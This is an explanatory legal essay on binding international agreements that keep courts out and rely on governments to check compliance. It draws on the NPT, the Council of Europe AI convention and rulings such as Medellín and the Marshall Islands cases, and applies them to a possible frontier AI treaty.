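# Binding international AI agreements with non-justiciable provisions and diplomatic verification

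## What binding, non-justiciable and diplomatic verification mean

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* is a 1968 agreement in which most of the world's states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Article VI requires every party, including the five that had already tested such weapons, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline, and no court has enforced the duty, though the Marshall Islands sued over it in 2014.

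Article VI is *binding*, which means that a party that breaks it commits a legal wrong. The treaty itself also leaves it *non-justiciable* before international courts. A matter is justiciable when a court has the power to rule on it, and none of the eleven articles in the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) gives any court that power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examine nuclear material in the states without nuclear weapons, but their job under Article III is to detect its diversion into weapons. The parties discuss progress on disarmament among themselves at review conferences, and nobody is assigned to inspect the nuclear-armed states for it. Article VIII scheduled the first conference for five years after the treaty took effect and lets a majority of the parties call more at five-year intervals.

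*Verification* means gathering and assessing information on whether a party keeps its obligations, whoever does the work. "Diplomatic verification", which is not an established legal term, here means verification in which governments judge compliance through reports, consultations and review meetings, without a court or an inspectorate that can issue binding findings.

### What makes an agreement binding

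The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation", so a protocol, an accord or an exchange of letters can be a treaty. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform.

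Much therefore depends on whether the states meant international law to govern what they wrote. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a set of guidelines for the Organization of American States, sorts agreements into treaties, contracts under domestic law, and political commitments. A *political commitment* is a promise that governments make to each other without intending to create legal obligations. Hollis warns that no "magic words" turn a text into a treaty. The verb "shall" usually indicates one, but drafters can soften it to "shall work towards". Governments also differ in how they tell a treaty from a political commitment, so Hollis advises negotiators to tell each other, or state in the text, which kind they think they are making.

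The standard example of a political commitment is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of promises on security and human rights between the Western and Soviet blocs. Its parties specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) read this as a signal that international law would not govern the Act. They add that without such a signal, significant agreements between states are presumed to be legally binding.

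Some officials have doubted that any treaty binds a state internationally. John Bolton, a former US Assistant Secretary of State, told a congressional committee in 1997 that treaties are law only for domestic purposes and otherwise "simply 'political'". The law professor Frederic Kirgis replied for the American Society of International Law (ASIL) in *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*, mostly by citing US practice. When France breached a 1946 agreement on air services, the United States asserted a breach of international law and took countermeasures, which an arbitral tribunal upheld. Congress and the executive branch have also argued for years over which of them may make and end international agreements, a dispute that would matter little if the agreements weren't binding.

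This is good evidence that governments regard treaties as law, but much weaker evidence that they behave differently because of it. Daniel Bodansky, a scholar of climate law, made both points in *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), an essay published by the Carnegie Council. States take more care over treaties than over political texts, which would be irrational if legal form made no difference. But measuring the difference would require an agreement's legal form to vary while everything else stayed constant, and that rarely happens.

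### Why a court may be unable to rule

A domestic court can hear a lawsuit without the defendant's consent, but the International Court of Justice has no jurisdiction over a state that hasn't consented to it. The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) calls this a fundamental principle. In that case, Bosnia and Herzegovina claimed that Serbia was responsible for genocide. Montenegro had formed a single state with Serbia at the time of the events, but it was not that state's legal successor and had not consented to the case, so the Court proceeded against Serbia alone. *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, confirms that the rule still applies.

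States can consent in several ways. Donoghue (2021), in *Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, a speech by the Court's then president, gives rough shares for the cases submitted up to then:

- In about 40% of cases the main basis was a treaty, typically one with an article that sends disputes about it to the Court.
- In about 30% it was an "optional clause" declaration, by which a state accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance towards any other state that has done the same. Seventy-four states had one in force in 2021.
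- In about 15% the two states signed a special agreement to submit a dispute that already existed.

A state can also accept jurisdiction after another state has sued it. Even if a treaty has no court clause, the Court may still have jurisdiction over a dispute about it under declarations that both states have made. Drafters who want to be sure of excluding the Court's jurisdiction therefore have to do more than omit the clause.

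Donoghue stresses that the judges read consent strictly. In 2019 they heard India's complaint that Pakistan had denied consular access to Mr Jadhav, an Indian national whom a Pakistani military court had sentenced to death. India also argued that the sentence violated a human rights treaty. Pakistan did not object to the Court's jurisdiction over that argument, but the judges still declined to consider it because the only consent before them concerned the treaty on consular relations.

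Domestic courts take their powers from national law, which may require them to set a treaty aside. In the United States, as ASIL's account explains, Congress can pass a statute that overrides an earlier treaty. American courts then follow the statute, but the country is in breach of the treaty unless international law recognises an excuse. Judges may also decline to apply a treaty because it needs legislation first, or because they see the dispute as a "political question" that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. A provision can therefore be non-justiciable in domestic courts but not in international ones, or the reverse.

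### A breach is still a wrong

Bosnia's case also produced the clearest judicial statement that an obligation still binds a state when no court can hear a dispute about it. The International Court of Justice (2007) had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention, so it could not rule on other alleged violations of the laws of war, however grave. It said that obligations outside its jurisdiction still "retain their validity and legal force", and that states remain responsible for breaking them. The judges cited *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2006), in which the court had found that it had no jurisdiction over Congo's claims against Rwanda.

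Under the general rules on breach, a state can also be responsible for a wrongful act without a court's verdict. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out these rules in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of them as customary law. They define a wrongful act as conduct that international law attributes to a state and that breaches one of that state's obligations. The state must then stop the act if it is continuing, keep performing the original obligation and make reparation.

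Under the rules of attribution, the acts of a ministry or a parliament count as the state's own, but a company's acts generally do not unless the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, the company exercises governmental authority, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own. A treaty aimed at companies will therefore usually have to oblige each state to regulate them or to prevent some outcome, and a state breaches the treaty by failing to do so.

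Without a court, the injured state can complain through diplomatic channels or cut off benefits it never owed, such as foreign aid. It can also take *countermeasures*, acts that would normally breach its own obligations but that the law excuses as a proportionate response to the other side's breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention adds a remedy for a *material* breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the other party may then suspend or end it. If it has many parties, the others must normally agree unanimously to do so, but one state may suspend its own performance if it is specially affected, or if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example of the latter.

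All of these remedies leave the injured state to decide for itself whether a breach took place. If it is mistaken, its countermeasure is itself a breach. The accused state will have its own reading of the facts and the text, and nobody can overrule that reading.

### Four steps in dealing with a breach

Complaints that a treaty "has no enforcement" tend to treat four separate tasks as one. Different people can do these tasks, and some may not be done by anyone.

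1. *Gathering information.* Governments file declarations, inspectors take samples, satellites take photographs.
2. *Judging compliance.* Somebody decides whether the facts amount to a breach.
3. *Settling disputes.* The parties resolve a disagreement about the facts or about what the treaty means. Abbott and colleagues arrange the methods on a scale that runs from pure political bargaining through mediation and non-binding arbitration to binding arbitration and courts.
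4. *Imposing consequences.* Other states suspend the treaty, withdraw benefits or take countermeasures, or the UN Security Council acts. The Council ordered inspections, the destruction of weapons and compensation from Iraq without waiting for a court.

Verification covers gathering information and judging compliance. It is diplomatic mainly because governments do the judging. They can use satellite images, as long as they draw the conclusions themselves and argue about them with each other. An agreement's legal form does not determine how strong its verification is. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment but had intensive inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty, has no inspectorate.

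### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues proposed rating agreements like these on three scales, so that political scientists and lawyers could compare them without arguing over which count as "real" law. *Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. *Precision* is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties give to third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make new rules. Drafters can in principle choose any combination of levels on the three scales.

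Binding agreements without courts combine high obligation with low delegation, and their precision varies. Abbott and colleagues classify the US–Soviet arms control treaties and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as precise. The 1985 ozone convention was just as binding, but most of its commitments were general. They also cite Article VI of the NPT as an example of a vague provision. Roscini, in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*, calls it perhaps the most ambiguous provision in the NPT and recalls that the nuclear-weapon states had resisted including any disarmament element.

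Vague rules are a bigger problem when there is no court to interpret them. Domestic law can use standards such as "do not drive recklessly" because judges apply them case by case and build up precedents. Between states, the governments that an imprecise rule is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves. Abbott and colleagues argue that some provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance with them. A precise rule is not necessarily a strict one, though. In their example, on a road where people normally drive at 50 miles per hour, a sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them down, but a limit of 55 will not.

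The delegation scale has a drawback for the present subject, which is that it covers both courts and monitoring bodies. States often accept one and refuse the other. Splitting them apart gives a clearer picture:

| Agreement | Legal force | Access to an international court | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention (1948) | Treaty | Yes, any party to a dispute may go to the International Court of Justice | No body of its own; parties may call on UN organs to act |
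| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Treaty | No court clause | No common body; each party watches the others with its own means |
| NPT (1968) | Treaty | No court clause | IAEA inspections in states without nuclear weapons; review conferences for disarmament |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Political commitment | None | Regular review conferences |

The Helsinki Final Act has the weakest legal form in the table, yet Bodansky, in an essay for the Carnegie Council, ranks it among the most successful human rights instruments. Bodansky credits its review conferences, which gave campaigners inside the Soviet bloc something to organise around and kept foreign attention on how their governments treated them. This is one scholar's reading of one case, but it is a reason not to dismiss review meetings as a poor substitute for a court.

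Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. States might want to limit its development, or at least report it to one another, because a model built in one country could cause harm in others. It could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, or it could escape its developers' control.

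## How treaty texts bind states and keep courts out

Few treaties contain a sentence that bars every court from hearing every dispute. Drafters usually come close to this with one or more of seven techniques, each of which leaves some route to court open. Most of the techniques deal with international courts, and domestic courts need separate treatment.

### Silence, case-by-case consent and opting in

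The NPT's drafters left courts out of the treaty. Silence is easy to negotiate, but it leaves states free to sue under optional-clause declarations, as the Marshall Islands did in its disarmament case against the United Kingdom. The International Court of Justice dismissed the case in October 2016 without reaching the merits. In February 2017, a ministerial statement to the British Parliament, *International Court of Justice* (Duncan, 2017), announced that the government had amended its declaration. The new text excludes disputes connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons, unless the other four nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have also accepted the Court's jurisdiction and joined the proceedings. Britain could add this exclusion alone because each state writes its own declaration. For the same reason, a treaty's drafters can't count on every party adding one, or on a later government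 keeping it.

Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only "with the consent, in each case, of all parties to the dispute". Article XI, which the Centre for International Law's entry on the *1959 Antarctic Treaty* reproduces, adds that states that can't agree on going to the Court must keep looking for a settlement by other peaceful means. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, despite having one of the strongest inspectorates in arms control. Its Article XIV allows referral to the Court "by mutual consent". The treaty organisation's Executive Council, made up of member states, may help to settle a dispute and may ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises the request.

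Two states can always take a dispute to the Court if both want to, so the practical value of these clauses is as a defence against lawsuits based on optional-clause declarations. Australia and the United Kingdom, among others, exclude from their declarations any dispute that the parties have agreed to settle by some other method. A state sued over Antarctica could argue that Article XI is such an agreement, which it could not do if the treaty had no clause on disputes. The argument might fail, because Article XI lists judicial settlement among its methods.

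The 1992 UN climate convention lets each party choose whether to accept binding dispute settlement. Under Article 14, a party may declare that it "recognizes as compulsory" the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, arbitration, or both, towards any other party that has accepted the same obligation. Article 24 of the 2015 Paris Agreement applies the same procedure to disputes about that agreement.

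Only two of the convention's nearly 200 parties have opted in, according to the list kept by the United Nations, with which states deposit their declarations. The Netherlands accepts both the Court and arbitration. The Solomon Islands accepts only arbitration, under procedures that the parties were to adopt "as soon as practicable" and had still not adopted three decades later. UNFCCC's *Declarations Status of Ratification of the Convention*, a page by the convention's secretariat, also lists an acceptance by Tuvalu, probably because of a copying error. The entry repeats the Solomon Islands' declaration word for word, including the country's name, and the UN list has a different declaration for Tuvalu. For the Paris Agreement, the declarations collected by WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, include only one acceptance, by the Netherlands for its European territory. Opting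 in works only between states that have both done it, so the Netherlands can neither sue nor be sued under the agreement's Article 24.

Conciliation is the one procedure in Article 14 that a state can't refuse. If a dispute is still unsettled a year after one party notified the other of it, either can demand a conciliation commission. The commission can only make recommendations, which the parties must consider in good faith.

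Almost all states have declined to opt in, but the climate treaties have still come before the Court. The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion, which has no defendant whose consent is needed, and the Court gave one on climate change in July 2025. It explained that a country may be responsible for breaching its climate obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Court Details Countries' Climate Obligations*. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but neither an opt-in clause nor any of the other techniques can guarantee that no judge will ever interpret a treaty.

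### Excluded chapters and security exceptions

Trade agreements usually have a dispute procedure, in which a panel of arbitrators rules on complaints, but drafters exclude particular subjects from it. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement signed in 2018, sets out its panel procedure in Chapter 28. Its chapter on competition policy obliges each party to have laws against anticompetitive business conduct, but provides that "No Party shall have recourse to dispute settlement under Chapter 28" over anything in that chapter. The same sentence appears in the chapters on development, small businesses and regulatory coherence, among others. The labour and environment chapters allow a panel, but only after consultations have failed.

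An exclusion can also be temporary. Malaysia and Vietnam were each shielded from panels for two years on certain electronic commerce rules, which gave them time to change their existing laws.

A party with a complaint about competition policy can still demand consultations. It may also be able to bring the complaint under a different chapter. For example, if the complaint is about government support for a state-owned company, the chapter on state-owned enterprises may cover it, and panels can hear disputes under that chapter. Drafters who exclude one chapter from panel review therefore need to check which others cover the same conduct.

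Security exceptions work differently, because the tribunal can still hear the case but the exception limits what it can decide. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that underlies world trade law, lets a party take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The words "it considers" make the clause *self-judging*. The GATT also lists the circumstances the exception covers, such as war "or other emergency in international relations", so a panel can at least ask whether there was an emergency. The CPTPP's exception has no such list.

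Lawyers disagree about how much a self-judging clause leaves for a tribunal to decide. On the broadest view, the state only has to invoke the clause. On a narrower view, a tribunal can still ask whether the state acted in good faith, which the Vienna Convention requires in performing any treaty. A footnote in the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru settles the matter for that treaty by providing that if a party invokes the security exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

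A clause like that would be dangerous in an agreement on frontier AI. Governments already treat the most capable models as a matter of national security, so a party could plausibly invoke the exception for almost any breach. The exception would excuse the breach as well as prevent a court from ruling on it, leaving the parties nothing to discuss at a review meeting. Drafters who only want to avoid courts would do better to deny them jurisdiction and leave the obligation intact.

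### Wording that gives a judge little to apply

Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive national climate plans, while developed countries "should" continue taking the lead with economy-wide emission cuts. The final draft used "shall" for both until the United States objected in the last hours of the conference. *Analysing the legal scope of the Paris Agreement and related commitments* (Torre-Schaub, Chabason and colleagues, 2020) describes the agreement as a treaty whose binding force varies by provision.

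A treaty provision that uses "shall" may still require only an effort. Lawyers distinguish a *duty of result*, which a state breaches if it fails to bring about a specified outcome, from a *duty of conduct*, which requires it to make a proper attempt. Under the Paris Agreement, filing a climate plan is a duty of result, and compliance is easy to check. Carrying out the plan is a duty of conduct. Parties need only "pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving" their targets, so a country that misses its target hasn't necessarily breached the agreement. Torre-Schaub and colleagues argue that a country that takes no national measures at all could be in breach towards the other parties, but it is debatable whether taking inadequate measures would also be a breach.

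Domestic judges may still use provisions like these. In 2020, France's highest administrative court held that the climate treaties had no direct effect in French law, but that judges must take them into account when interpreting laws that have direct effect.

Unlike silence and opt-in clauses, soft wording hampers reviewers as much as judges. A review meeting can't easily conclude that a state has failed to "pursue" something. Soft wording is therefore probably the worst of the seven techniques for an agreement that relies on governments to judge compliance. Duties of conduct are less of a problem if they are specific. For example, a reviewer could use inspection records to check whether a state had met a duty to "inspect every licensed facility twice a year".

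### Reservations and domestic courts

A *reservation* is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a provision for itself. The Genocide Convention sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. When the United States ratified the convention in 1988, it added a reservation that "the specific consent of the United States is required in each case". Rwanda's reservation to the same article helped defeat Congo's claims in 2006. Reservations are reciprocal, meaning the other side can rely on them too, so a state that avoids the Court this way also loses the chance to sue there. Drafters can ban reservations if they want every party to face the same rules.

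A state can keep a treaty out of its own courts by declaring it *non-self-executing*, meaning that domestic judges can't enforce it until the legislature passes a law to implement it. The United States has done this with several human rights treaties. *The Judicial Enforceability and Legal Effects of Treaty Reservations, Understandings, and Declarations* (Chung, 2016) traces the practice to the early 1950s, when Senator John Bricker proposed a constitutional amendment to make all treaties non-self-executing. The amendment failed by one vote, and senators began attaching conditions to individual treaties instead. According to the law professor Louis Henkin, whom Chung quotes, reservations protect the country from outside judgment, and declarations stop its own judges from applying international standards to it.

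Some senators have doubted whether courts would respect these conditions. Chung reviewed about 650 American cases and 300 international ones, and found that courts consistently enforced the conditions unless the treaty expressly prohibited them. The American evidence is solid, but the international finding is more tentative because only fourteen of those cases discussed such conditions.

Negotiators can also put the bar on domestic court claims in the treaty itself, so that it covers every party. The 2016 trade agreement between the European Union and Canada has a clause that forbids reading it "as permitting this Agreement to be directly invoked in the domestic legal systems" of the parties.

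Neither version stops domestic courts from applying a law passed to carry out the treaty. In *Bond v. United States*, which Chung discusses, federal prosecutors charged a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on another woman's property in revenge for an affair. They used the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, itself a treaty without direct domestic force. The Supreme Court interpreted the statute and threw out the conviction in 2014. An AI agreement that obliges states to regulate developers would need similar statutes in many countries, and companies would challenge them in court. A non-self-executing declaration can at most ensure that the national legislature decides what law those courts apply.

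### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Council of Europe, 2024), the first treaty devoted to AI, combines several of these techniques. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and it invited other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, to help negotiate the treaty.

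A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion over how to carry them out. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the preparatory study's reasons for choosing this form: detailed rules on AI might be premature, they might obstruct innovation, and fewer states would accept them.

**Core duties.** Nearly all of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures. An explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty confirms that existing laws may be enough, and that non-binding guidance can count as a measure. The verbs become weaker as the duties become more specific to AI:

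- Article 4 requires measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with human rights obligations.
- Article 5 requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions.
- Article 12 requires, "as appropriate", measures to promote the reliability of AI systems.
- Under Article 13, each party "is called upon to enable" controlled environments for testing AI.
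- Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It doesn't have to impose one.

Article 4 is the firmest of these, and the explanatory report calls it an obligation of result. But the report also explains that the convention creates no new human rights obligations, so the parties already owed that result under other treaties. Stoyanova argues that the convention's abstraction doesn't necessarily make its duties less robust. That is a fair reading of Article 4, but it is harder to accept for Articles 12 and 13, where it isn't clear what would count as a breach.

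A party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets the party either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary, and requires it to declare its choice. Stoyanova, who went through the published drafts, identifies this indirect treatment of companies as one of the main ways negotiators lowered the level of protection.

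Parties need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though these must still comply with other international law. The exemption omits the words "it considers", so it is not self-judging on its face, and the explanatory report adds that dual-use systems remain covered when states use them for purposes other than national security. No court applies that distinction, so in practice each state will draw it for itself. The convention also excludes national defence, as well as research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption covers much of the training and internal testing of a new frontier model, the stages that a limit on dangerous development would most need to reach.

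Each party to the convention must report within two years of joining, and "periodically thereafter", on what it has done about public authorities and companies. The convention sets no interval for the later reports and gives no outside body the power to check any report. Article 26 leaves oversight to each country, which must have independent bodies with the necessary powers and resources.

Representatives of the parties discuss problems in the **Conference of the Parties**, which may recommend interpretations. The recommendations aren't binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. No article fixes a date for meetings. Under Article 23, the Council's Secretary General convenes the Conference "whenever necessary", and in any case when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks. The explanatory report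 describes this more narrowly, as if the Conference could meet only after such a request. The lack of a fixed schedule is a poor start for a treaty that depends on review, although the parties could still set one.

Under Article 29, parties settle disputes "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice", including through the Conference. No state can force another into any particular procedure. As with the Antarctic Treaty, a court can hear a dispute only if both sides agree or have accepted its jurisdiction elsewhere.

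Courts may still give the convention some effect indirectly. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals against Council of Europe members under a different treaty, and Stoyanova notes that it routinely consults outside treaties when interpreting that one. Within the European Union, the convention takes effect only through EU law, chiefly the AI Act, which EU and national courts apply. Neither route applies to parties outside Europe.

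### What an injured state can do without a court

The remedies come from general international law, so they are much the same whichever technique the drafters used.

An injured state normally starts with a *protest*, a formal statement that another state has broken the treaty and should stop. A protest applies pressure and also protects the injured state's legal position. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knows about a breach and appears to accept it can lose the right to suspend or end the treaty over that breach.

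Article 60 allows suspension or termination for a material breach, subject to the limits described earlier for treaties with many parties. Under Article 65, a state that plans to do either must give written notice of what it intends and why, then wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. If the accused state objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. If they do not reach one within a year, either can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General, which ends in a non-binding report. This procedure applies between parties to the Vienna Convention even if the treaty in dispute has no dispute clause, but the United States has never ratified the Convention.

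*Countermeasures* don't have to involve the treaty the other state broke. The International Law Commission's articles require the injured state to first demand compliance and, except in urgent cases, offer to negotiate. The measures must be reversible as far as possible and can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

The freedom to respond under a different treaty would be useful for frontier AI. Suppose states agreed to cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and one of them exceeded the cap. If the others responded by exceeding it too, they would add to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. They could instead stop exporting advanced chips to the violator. This would be unfriendly but lawful if they had never promised to export the chips. If a trade agreement required the exports, they would have to defend the ban as a countermeasure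 or under a security exception.

Countermeasures fit the Council of Europe's convention much less well. If a government uses AI to abuse its own population, other parties suffer no direct injury, and they can't respond by abusing their own populations. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention also bars states from suspending provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. Under the Commission's articles, any party may still demand that the violator stop, because the violator owes the duty to all parties. The Commission deliberately left open whether states without a direct injury may take countermeasures.

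Finally, a state can *withdraw*. The NPT text published by UNODA allows this if a party "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance. A party can leave the AI convention with about the same notice and without giving a reason. Leaving the UN climate convention takes a year. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, so its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. Withdrawal doesn't cancel responsibility for earlier breaches. But it is a weak remedy, because it frees the violator from its duties towards the state that leaves, and a violator can also withdraw. A long notice period at least gives the other parties time to react.

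| Technique | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silence on courts | The treaty itself gives no court jurisdiction | States can still sue under optional-clause declarations |
| Court only if all disputing parties agree | Either side can refuse, but both must keep seeking a settlement | The accused state has little reason to agree |
| Opt-in jurisdiction | Willing states can accept a court among themselves | Hardly any state opts in |
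| Excluded chapters | Some duties go to panels and others only to consultation | A state may reframe its complaint under a chapter that panels can hear |
| Self-judging security exception | A tribunal can hear the case but must largely defer to the state | It can excuse the breach itself, and almost any breach of an AI treaty could qualify |
| Soft verbs and duties of conduct | A judge has no clear standard to apply | Unless the duty is specific, reviewers have no clear standard either |
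| Reservations and non-self-executing declarations | One state escapes a court clause, or keeps the treaty out of its own courts | Duties become uneven, and domestic courts still apply implementing laws |

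## What courts have ruled when asked to enforce such provisions

American judges have refused to enforce treaty provisions that leave compliance to governments. International judges have been more willing to explain what such provisions require, but they have rarely had the power to order a state to comply. The main rulings concern consular rights, nuclear disarmament, trade and climate change.

### Diplomatic remedies in American courts

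Texas police arrested José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, in 1993 for his part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls. They did not tell him that he had a right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations to have the Mexican consulate notified. A Texas court sentenced him to death. The United States had accepted a protocol that sends disputes about that convention to the International Court of Justice. Mexico sued there, and in 2004 the Court ruled in *Avena* that the United States must review the convictions and sentences of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans, even if they had raised the violation too late under state law. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused.

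In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that Texas courts did not have to apply the International Court of Justice's *Avena* judgment, although no one disputed that it bound the United States internationally. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, not as an instruction to judges.

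Article 94 also provides that if a state ignores a judgment, the other party may go to the UN Security Council. Roberts treated this diplomatic remedy as evidence that the treaty's makers did not intend domestic courts to enforce the judgments. The United States has a veto in the Council, and its presidents and senators had always considered using it to avoid compliance an option. Automatic enforcement by domestic courts would remove that option. Only Congress can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law, so Bush's instruction didn't help Medellín either, and Texas executed him that August.

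An agreement that provides for consultations and review meetings therefore gives an American judge a reason, though not a conclusive one, not to enforce it, even if it never mentions domestic courts. Roberts accepted that some treaties are self-executing, depending on their text, and he contrasted "undertakes" with "shall" and "must".

Nine years later, a federal appeals court applied the same approach to the NPT's disarmament article. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had detonated 67 nuclear weapons, sued the United States in California in 2014 for failing to negotiate in good faith. It sought a declaration of breach and an order that the United States take "all steps necessary" to comply within a year, including convening disarmament talks. The US government conceded that the treaty is legally binding and that a breach may have international legal consequences. It argued only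 that an American court should not decide the matter.

The judges agreed, on three overlapping grounds, in the Ninth Circuit's *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States of America* (2017):

- Article VI is non-self-executing. It calls on the president to negotiate and on the Senate to approve a future treaty, and it gives judges no standard for deciding which measures are "effective" or what counts as "an early date".
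- The Marshall Islands lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because a court that can't enforce Article VI can't repair any injury from a breach of it.
- The claims raised political questions. The Constitution leaves it to the president to decide when and with whom to negotiate, and an order to convene talks would put judges "in the role of nanny to the executive".

The judges also relied on the diplomatic record in keeping the treaty out of court. At the 2010 review conference, forty years after the treaty took effect, the parties had agreed that states should pursue concerns about compliance "by diplomatic means".

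Davis (2016), in *Promise Despite Overreach in Marshall Islands v. United States*, predicted that the lawsuit would fail but argued that a state might succeed if it asked only for a declaration of breach. The Ninth Circuit later ruled out such declarations too, at least for non-self-executing provisions, because a declaration presupposes a right that a court can remedy.

A more precise duty, such as a cap on training compute, would weaken the parts of this reasoning that depend on vagueness, but it might not change the result. The judges quoted law professor Carlos Vázquez's suggestion that a claim under an arms control treaty could be non-justiciable even if the duty were clear, because it bears so closely on national security.

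### The disarmament duty at the International Court of Justice

International judges had already read the same article very differently. The UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges split evenly on the central answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether that held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

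The judges then addressed disarmament, which the Assembly had not asked about. They concluded unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Article VI mentions only pursuing negotiations, but the judges read the duty as requiring disarmament itself. The Ninth Circuit later called Article VI "at most a hortatory directive".

Campaigners and politicians could now cite the opinion. By November 1996, a member of the Irish parliament had asked about using Ireland's presidency of the European Union to enforce the Court's findings (Oireachtas, 1996). Thirty years later, the nuclear-armed states still haven't concluded a disarmament treaty.

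In April 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states in The Hague to try to turn the opinion into a judgment. According to Davis, only three of them accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and of those, only the United Kingdom was a party to the NPT. The British case was therefore the only one in which the judges might have ruled on a breach of Article VI itself.

The International Court of Justice did not reach the question of enforcement in the Marshall Islands' case against Britain, because it found that the two countries had no dispute when the case began. The court's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) explains that two states must hold clearly opposite views, and that the accused state must have known this or could not have been unaware of it. The Marshall Islands relied on a speech it had given in Nayarit, Mexico, two months before suing, in which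 it accused the nuclear-armed states of failing to meet their legal obligations. But Britain had not attended the conference, and the speech did not identify anything that Britain in particular had done wrong. The judges also held that filing a lawsuit can't itself create the required dispute.

The judges split eight to eight, and President Ronny Abraham decided the case with his casting vote. Abraham had expressed reservations about this line of case law when the Court established it, but felt bound to follow it. Vice-President Yusuf dissented, objecting that the majority had made the accused state's awareness a new precondition.

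The Marshall Islands could have sent a diplomatic note accusing Britain by name, which might have been enough to establish a dispute, and then sued again. Britain prevented this four months after the ruling by amending its declaration.

### How far judges review a security exception

From January 2016, Russia stopped road and rail traffic bound for Kazakhstan from entering directly from Ukraine. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia invoked the GATT's security exception rather than defending the restrictions on their merits, and argued that invoking it ended the panel's jurisdiction. The WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) notes that no earlier panel had had to interpret the exception.

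The panel rejected Russia's argument about jurisdiction and then ruled in Russia's favour. It divided the exception into three questions, which the law firm HSF Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019) sets out:

1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? The panel decides this for itself.
2. Did the state act to protect its essential security interests? The panel reviews this lightly.
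3. Was the action necessary? The state alone decides.

On the second question, the panel asked only whether the measures were "not implausible" as protection for the interests Russia had cited, according to a trade law blog's post on *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019). Russia easily met this standard because it had been in armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014.

Only the first question constrains states much, and it depends on the GATT's list of circumstances. If an AI agreement copied the words "it considers necessary" without such a list, a tribunal that followed this panel could check little beyond whether the state's claim was plausible.

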